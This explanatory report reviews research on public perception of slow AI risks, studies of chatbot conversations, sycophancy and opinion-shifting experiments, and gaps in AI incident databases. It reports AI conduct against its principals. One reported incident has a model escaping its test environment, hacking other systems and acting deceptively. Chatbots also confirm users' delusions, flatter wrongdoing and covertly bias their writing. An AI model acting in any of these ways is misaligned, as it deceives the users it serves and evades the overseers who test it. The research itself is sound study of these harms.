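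Participants who saw the lake record rated climate change's effect on the town at about 6.6 on a ten-point scale, on average, compared with 5.9 for those who saw the temperatures. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a modest effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake record would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperatures about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

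The researchers tested the explanation with computer models and follow-up experiments on another 398 people. They concluded that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. To see how this can happen, suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0 °C, and winters vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. When the long-term average is −4 °C, the lake fails to freeze in about one winter in 44. At −2 °C it fails in about one winter in six, and at 0 °C in half of winters. The climate has warmed by the same amount in each half of the period, but someone looking at the record sees decades of reliable ice followed by frequent winters without it.

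Presentation alone can therefore make a slow change seem more serious, at least to people who see all eighty winters at once. Residents of the town see the current winter and remember a few others, so after ten years without ice, an open lake may seem normal to them. The graph counters this shifting baseline only if someone has kept the records and shows them to people.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the group that reacted more strongly judged the damage better, because both groups saw accurate information about equivalent trends. If people underestimate climate change compared with experts, showing them the lake record corrects this, but using the same technique for a trend that experts consider harmless would be scaremongering.

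It would also be harder to use for AI. Everyone in the town can see whether ice has formed, but there is no agreed threshold for when people have lost influence. One could check each year whether a tax office can still process returns with its AI systems switched off, but somebody would have to choose that test, and critics could fairly ask why it was chosen over others.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

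Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines presenting AI as a potential catastrophe, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

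The catastrophic headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Overall, participants remained much more worried about present harms, including biased decisions and lost jobs. Because the sample was so large, this is good evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out theory, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about everything else.

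The experiments are weaker evidence about which risks get priority. Extinction warnings could still take news coverage away from other AI risks, as COVID-19 did with older dangers, and an experiment on individual readers would not detect this. The headlines also contrasted distant catastrophe with present harm, and the slow risks fit neither description well. Misinformation is close to diffuse epistemic harm, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiments do not show how extinction warnings affect concern about a gradual loss of influence.

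### Jobs, children and the end of the world

Forcing people to choose between messages comes closer to measuring what they prioritize. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

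Jobs ranked first on average and children second, and the messages about children did about equally well however the researchers worded them. Existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method makes people weigh one message against another, so some theme must rank last. The ranking shows that warnings of extinction moved people less than warnings about jobs, but not that they had no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and they recommend leading with familiar harms. The ranking supports that recommendation, but their focus groups complicate it, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

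A British experiment produced a different ranking. Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, had sought funding through a Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to investigate why concern about AI leads to so little activism. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the group's March 2026 trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

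Extinction ranked last in both experiments, but jobs ranked first in the American one and well behind the environment in the other. The two rankings may not conflict, because the American experiment had no environmental theme. They show that a harm's rank depends a good deal on which other harms the researchers include.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result on extinction: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. If these explanations are right, a warning about gradual disempowerment should have one advantage over a warning about extinction, because it doesn't have to involve death, but it would still have to make people feel that the danger was relevant to their own lives.

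### The messages closest to slow AI risks

None of the six themes in the American test covered a gradual loss of influence or damage to shared knowledge. The closest to damage to shared knowledge was a message in the mental health group, in which a person says that AI was a good therapist until "it made me doubt what's even real". It performed so poorly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The researchers attribute this to its storytelling style, and the message describes one person's confusion, so it is a poor test of how people would react to a small loss of accuracy across society.

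Better evidence comes from focus groups that Engagious, an American opinion research firm, ran in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal participants used dials to register their reactions as they heard messages about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the argument that "AI is making people dumber" was not very persuasive, because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. They were much more willing to worry about children's education and development.

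That reaction is what one would expect if the harm is hard for its victims to notice. Participants saw the loss in other people's children but not in themselves, so a warning about diffuse epistemic harm may spread more easily when it concerns schools than when it concerns the adults hearing it.

In the second round, Engagious replaced the argument with "AI is dehumanizing", which did much better, especially among liberals. "Dehumanizing" could refer to weaker relationships, worse jobs or changing values, so people may agree with the statement while thinking of different harms. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about value drift, but it doesn't show that participants had value drift in mind.

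Warnings about loss of influence are also received better when somebody is to blame. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, showed voters statements drawn from prominent people with strong opinions about AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement described AI as working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and installing a rich and powerful elite. This is close to gradual disempowerment, except that an elite gains the power that ordinary people lose. The statement also mentions so many grievances that nobody can tell which one voters agreed with. A fair test would compare it with a version in which nobody ends up in charge.

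In a study at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The survey asked for a single probability covering both extinction and severe disempowerment, so a change in the answers could come from either. It did not ask about gradual disempowerment separately.

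### What a real incident adds

Engagious also changed its argument about catastrophe between rounds. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August it instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed talk of future catastrophes as scaremongering.

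The firm changed several parts of the script at once and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the older idea of signal value, in which an event matters because of what it seems to foreshadow. Gradual disempowerment is unlikely to produce an incident like that, because any single example, such as a ministry that can no longer explain its own decisions, would look like ordinary incompetence.

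Google searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside searches about AI and suicide after the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager. The 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park produced no such increase. Search figures are volatile and a poor measure of lasting concern, but the rise supports the forecast that chatbot-linked suicides would attract attention even though they involve a popular product. A visible event and an identifiable victim seem to outweigh the benefits people get from the product.

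In the experiment behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, however, readers saw AI stories about either one identifiable victim or a group, and they found the stories about one victim less vivid. The choice of victim appeared to affect their concern only through vividness. A warning about slow harm might therefore work without focusing on one victim, as long as it vividly described what happened to many people.

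### After the first reading

Most of the AI experiments measured people's reactions in the session where they read or heard the message. Many participants were online volunteers who had agreed to pay attention to something they might otherwise have scrolled past. The tests of mobilisation measured what people said they would do, except for the British petition, which took only a moment to sign. The experiments can show which warning gets a stronger initial response, but not which one people still remember after an election or a recession.

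A good experience with AI may also reassure people who have been warned about its risks. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, an experiment on AI health advice, people who had seen coverage stressing AI's risks perceived much more risk than those who had seen coverage stressing its benefits. Perceived risk fell when the AI did better than expected. With a general-purpose model, the reduction was large among people who had seen the risk coverage and not significant among those who had seen the favourable coverage.

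People can't tell from living in a house whether its radon level is dangerous, but they can test the air. Chatbot users have no comparable test for what they are losing, and the helpful answers they get are part of how the harm would occur. A realistic experiment would have to warn people once, let them use AI for several years and then ask what still worried them. None of these experiments followed anyone for nearly that long.

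## Studies of AI use that look for harms users do not report

If chatbot users can't tell what they are losing, researchers have to look for the losses. They can search large numbers of real conversations for signs of harm, or give some people an AI's help, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Researchers have used both methods to find effects that most users did not notice, some of them beneficial.

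### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers needed a kind of disempowerment that they could look for in a single conversation. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when they don't believe in that ranking. It might also draft a public comment for them that misstates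 their view. The study looked for the potential for each of these:

- **Reality distortion potential** arises when a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases, the AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** arises when the user hands moral judgements to the AI. A severe case is a user who says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.
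- **Action distortion potential** arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In severe cases, they do this across many parts of life.

The researchers measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom reveals what users truly value or what they did next. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the potential for harm exists even if the doctor behaves well.

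To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. The system then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

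Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The other two kinds were less common but appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability.

The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development was below 1 per cent, which lowered the overall average because software accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

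Users voiced a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the AI agreed emphatically, and the users built on its agreement. This was more common than the AI inventing falsehoods itself, which it rarely did. In other conversations, the AI called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them.

These rates are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A system that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it unless the right answer was "severe". Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to mistakes. If the AI wrongly gave a severe rating to just one harmless conversation in 2,000, errors would account for about two thirds of the severe reality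 distortion cases. In the other direction, the first filter discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

### A rise that nobody can explain

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The share with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10 per cent but rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

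The researchers could not identify the cause of the increase. Users brought more personal topics to Claude over the year, but the rate also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it developed over several months rather than jumping at release. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in the chatbot. The people leaving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of the ones they rate.

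Researchers with access to the company's own data therefore could not tell whether the problem was getting worse or just becoming more visible in the sample, and outsiders would have even less chance.

### From one in 1,300 to a daily total

A rare problem can still affect many people if the exposure is large enough. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite a figure of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT by February 2026. Suppose each user has one conversation a week, and severe reality distortion potential is as common as it was in the Claude study, at 0.76 per thousand conversations. Then:

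900 million ÷ 7 ≈ 129 million conversations a day

129 million × 0.76 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 98,000 severe cases a day

The first assumption is probably too low, since many people use ChatGPT more than once a week. The second could be wrong in either direction, because ChatGPT has different models and users, and any errors in the original ratings carry over. The result gives only the order of magnitude. *Who's in Charge?* similarly estimates 76,000 from a round figure of 100 million conversations a day.

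The total also counts conversations, not people. The study examined each conversation separately, so it doesn't show how many people were involved. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had ten a week would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one severe case in a year. But the risk is concentrated in personal conversations and among vulnerable users, so a smaller number of people probably have repeated severe cases.

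### Harms that get a thumbs-up

For each of the three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and they might have rated it just as highly. But if users had found these conversations unpleasant, their ratings should have been lower.

When there were signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it gave much lower ones. Some of those with regrets had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They knew something had gone wrong, often because the message had damaged the relationship. Most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy went on believing in it, so they saw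 no reason to complain.

Complaints are one of the main ways companies and regulators learn about faulty products. Radon produced none because people couldn't sense it. User ratings of AI are more misleading than an absence of complaints, because a company that relied on the ratings would count some of the harm as good service.

Ratings can also influence how developers train the next model. Developers often train with scores from a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will like. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgement. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This changed the share of disempowering answers little in either direction. That is a better result than raw user ratings would suggest, but it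 means that this part of training would not correct the problem.

People do complain about some of chatbots' effects on them. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examines 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about AI's dangers and the other about chatbot addiction. The most common problems concerned self-control, including dependency and relapse. Someone who tries to stop using a chatbot and fails has direct evidence of a problem, but someone whose judgement has become slightly worse does not. Because the communities attract people who are already worried, the posts show which harms users can recognise but can't be used to estimate how common those harms are.

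### Autocomplete with an opinion

Experiments can detect influence that users do not report. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Those who used an AI assistant built to favor one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side.

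Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further tests in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who saw autocomplete suggestions favouring it ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

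In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those who used the slanted assistant moved towards its position, and those who wrote alone did not. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning some participants about the bias before they started nor explaining it to others afterwards reduced the shift.

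That suggests that telling people about diffuse epistemic harm may not do much to reduce it. Warnings may work better when the AI is openly trying to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an American experiment conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, people discussed common economic misconceptions with a chatbot. The chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Users can treat a chatbot as an opponent in a discussion, but they may find autocomplete harder to resist because it suggests words for their own sentences.

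AI can influence simple perceptual judgements as well as opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Participants then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Their own bias had nearly disappeared before they worked with the AI, and it was larger afterwards.

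The researchers in these experiments chose biased AI systems, and the writing studies measured opinions soon after people had finished writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any writing assistant suggests some examples and arguments over others, even if its makers want it to avoid politics. But ordinary assistants probably favor one side less strongly and less consistently, so their effect on opinion could be much smaller. Nobody knows yet whether the shift in opinion lasts for weeks, though using the same assistant every day might keep renewing it.

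### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy can occur without a political slant, because the AI supports whatever the user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

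The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed felt more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers higher and were more inclined to use the chatbot again.

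Participants described the two chatbots as objective equally often, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). This may be because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called the actions "unconventional" but attributed them to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

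The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but the result suggests that flattery does less harm when compared with balanced advice than with criticism.

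In the main experiment, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory in advance, but it is the closest these experiments come to showing slow drift. People seemed to be comparing their friends with a chatbot that made them feel understood without any effort, and they might well conclude that their friends had become less understanding.

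Conlon and Schwardmann found a more favourable effect. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what a share price would do. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But it moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. The chatbot apparently supplied enough useful information to outweigh its sycophancy. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, the effect shrank, but people ended up no further apart than those who had used no AI.

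Before releasing the results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict them, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. If these predictions had been used as the expert baseline, the public would have looked complacent about a harm that did not occur in these tasks.

The findings also conflict on whether people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly flattering. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots on a personal problem, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. The subject may explain the difference, since people choosing an investment want information, while people who have just argued with their sister may want sympathy.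 The study of Claude conversations also found the highest rates of potential harm in those about personal matters.

### Better stories that resemble one another

A loss of variety is even harder for users to notice than a change of opinion, because it can be seen only by comparing many people's work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. The writers had no way of noticing this because they couldn't see one another's stories. Anderson and colleagues (2024) and Padmakumar and He (2024) also found that AI assistance could make people's ideas or essays more alike.

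People who switch to another chatbot may not get more varied answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. This similarity between models does not show that their users have begun to think alike.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones were written with AI. Readers judged the writers to be more opinionated, competent and positive, and to belong to more privileged groups, when they had used AI. The study did not measure variety directly, but AI changed readers' impressions of many different people in the same few directions.

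The writers objected to many of these distortions when they learned about them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text. The researchers also trained systems to favour text with fewer of the distortions, but writers were less willing to accept what these systems produced. Awareness alone may therefore do little to reduce this harm, because each writer gains from sounding more competent and any loss of variety affects everyone.

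In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people with different leanings made more similar decisions after consulting the same chatbot, which may also involve some loss of variety. Convergence is an improvement when there is a correct answer. When people are deciding how much to give away or which public policy to support, convergence could mean that they have learned something or lost some independence, and it is impossible to tell which from their decisions alone.

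Evidence from everyday use is mixed, as Qiu and colleagues found when they analysed the WildChat conversations.

### The update that users did notice

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. Within days users were sharing screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating people on giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

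OpenAI's own checks had not stopped the release. According to its later account, users who tried the new version beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later thought may have weakened an existing restraint on flattery. Users' ratings had not revealed the problem, but public ridicule exposed it almost immediately.

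Several things made this fault easy to see. It appeared suddenly, so users could compare the chatbot with the one they had used the week before. It was extreme enough to make single answers ridiculous, so a screenshot was enough evidence. Many people encountered it at the same time and could confirm to each other that it was real. The company to blame was also obvious, and it could fix the problem by restoring the previous version.

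If the same increase had happened over two years, users would have had no recent version to compare it with. They might have got used to it, as Twitter users got used to unusual weather. Each small step would also have produced fewer answers worth sharing.

The withdrawal removed the excess sycophancy but left the ordinary level. GPT-4o was one of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as theirs, with no clear trend over time. The lack of an upward trend is reassuring, but ridicule may only stop flattery from becoming absurd, and flattery that sounds sensible can still mislead people.

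### When handing over a decision is reasonable

Most of the conversations that *Who's in Charge?* flagged may have done no harm. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, and signs of a regretted action in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted. They consider these figures a lower bound, because a harm counted only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Value drift is especially likely to be missed, since people whose values have changed have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot that something went wrong.

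Separate conversations also cannot show how a person changes over the years. A single transcript could look the same whether the user is saving time on one difficult message or asks for help with every message and may be losing the ability to write them. Even three weeks is a short time to look for such changes. The only evidence here about heavier use runs against this concern. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the chatbot than the other participants did. But people who choose to use AI often may differ from the rest in other ways.

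It can also be sensible to let an AI decide, just as it can be sensible to follow a doctor's advice, and some lost skills, such as navigating by the stars, are rarely missed. The researchers accept that deference and lost skills are not harmful in themselves, and that in a crisis a user's immediate safety should come before their independence. Their rating scale nevertheless treats regularly asking an AI what to do as a sign of potential harm, even if the advice is good. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect users who were glad to hand over a decision and had good reason to do so.

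Researchers could ask users months later whether they still agreed with what they had done. This would identify many regrets that never appear in a transcript. It would work less well for people whose values had changed in the meantime, because they would judge what they did by their new values.

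## What news-based records of AI incidents include and leave out

Only a few companies hold enough chatbot conversations to search them for harm. Most other people who want to know what harm AI has done use an incident database, a public catalogue that volunteers or software compile mainly from news reports. Researchers rely on three in particular: the AI Incident Database, a repository called AIAAIC, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. A harm usually enters these databases only after the news media report it, and they seldom report harms that develop slowly.

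### Volunteers, editors and language models

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where shared records of accidents have helped make flying safer. Aviation has investigators who examine each crash, but the AI database relies on what journalists and others have published. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read about an incident.

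Editors then decide whether and how to file each submission. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell them to look for a specific event, a harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and a causal role for AI. To check the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They file general hazards and statistical patterns separately as "issues", or leave them out.

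AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also combines public submissions with human editing. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes harms that build up slowly and sudden harms that stay secret.

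The OECD relies mostly on software to compile its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to harm, and everything else. About ten a day qualify as incidents or hazards, although the same page elsewhere gives the figure as 30. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. By mid-2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

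Definitions account for only some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database also accepts a "traceable episode", so a lender's algorithm that wrongly rejected people for years could qualify if editors could identify the decisions and the people affected. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events", which leaves even more room for slow harms. But the OECD's monitor can classify only what journalists write about, and they have little reason to cover a problem that is only slightly worse than last year.

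The AI Incident Database has a label for damage to "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know, check or reason from reliable information. Atherton and McGregor intend it for incidents that affect a bounded audience, institution or process, such as voters who saw a particular fake video, so it does not fit diffuse epistemic harm. Such harm would not necessarily qualify even if it affected many people, since the guide warns editors that thousands of complaints about a service outage do not make it an incident. That is sensible for outages, but if a million people each became slightly worse at judging evidence, every case would be too small to enter and the total would be a statistical pattern rather than an incident.

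### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters:

1. **Detection:** the harm occurs and somebody can detect it.
2. **Attribution:** somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. **Recording:** somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure and reporting:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
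5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Modest differences at each filter compound into a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of sudden harms pass each of the six filters, compared with 50 per cent of slow ones. About 53 per cent of the sudden harms would reach the database (0.9⁶), but only 1.6 per cent of the slow ones (0.5⁶). The database would then include sudden harms at 34 times the rate of slow ones, even if nobody had decided to favour them.

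The three slow AI risks would tend to fail the first two filters, because people seldom notice small errors in their beliefs or gradual changes in their values, and they may not attribute a loss of influence to AI.

Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to include harms that are acute, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI, especially when the victims speak English and have the means to make themselves heard. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. They give bias cases that reach court a moderate chance of inclusion. Their example of a harm likely to be left out is a hypothetical credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

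These lists are reasoned judgements, since nobody has a complete set of AI harms to compare with the databases, but the contents of the databases fit them well. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI. In all but one of the cases where false information invented by an AI harmed people's rights, the harm happened in a courtroom. Chatbots presumably mislead people about their rights elsewhere too, but court filings are dated and signed, and the opposing side has a strong reason to check them. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an invented precedent normally counts as an incident once a lawyer has filed it, but not if somebody catches it in a private draft.

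A harm spread across many small cases can enter these records if an institution reacts to it. Several magazines closed their online submission portals after receiving more poor AI-written work than their editors could handle. No single submission had done much damage, but the closures gave reporters an event to cover.

The databases may also misrepresent who gets hurt. Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. The researchers suggest that harms which accumulate over time, including weaker critical thinking and psychological addiction, may fall largely on users. Anyone who set priorities by counting entries would therefore pay too little attention to users.

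Work is one of the first places where gradual disempowerment might show up, and the databases favour harm to particular people there too. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the AI Incident Database in August 2024 and classified 57 of its 721 incidents as being about AI's effects on workers. Among the news reports on those incidents, 55 matched the search term "hiring" and 30 matched "worker death", but only four matched "unemployment". Ledford also found that 35 per cent of the incidents affecting American workers in the OECD monitor were labelled "future threat", compared with 25 per cent of incidents overall. Jobs that companies never advertised are also hard to record in a database of events.

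### Why six times as many entries didn't mean six times the danger

Even for harms that the databases record, the number of entries is a poor guide to the danger, because it depends on how many people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely somebody is to report the harm. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors by estimating exposure, the number of times the harm could have occurred.

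Their main example is the number of conversations in which Americans talked to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests, and three were general accounts that combined many cases.

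To estimate the true totals, the researchers started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all American chatbot users, whose number they put at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they then estimated that about 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of that year. Adding up the months gives these totals:

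| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

The harm per exposure is the number of conversations with a harmful response divided by the number in which one could have occurred:

2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60 per cent

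2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million ≈ 33 per cent

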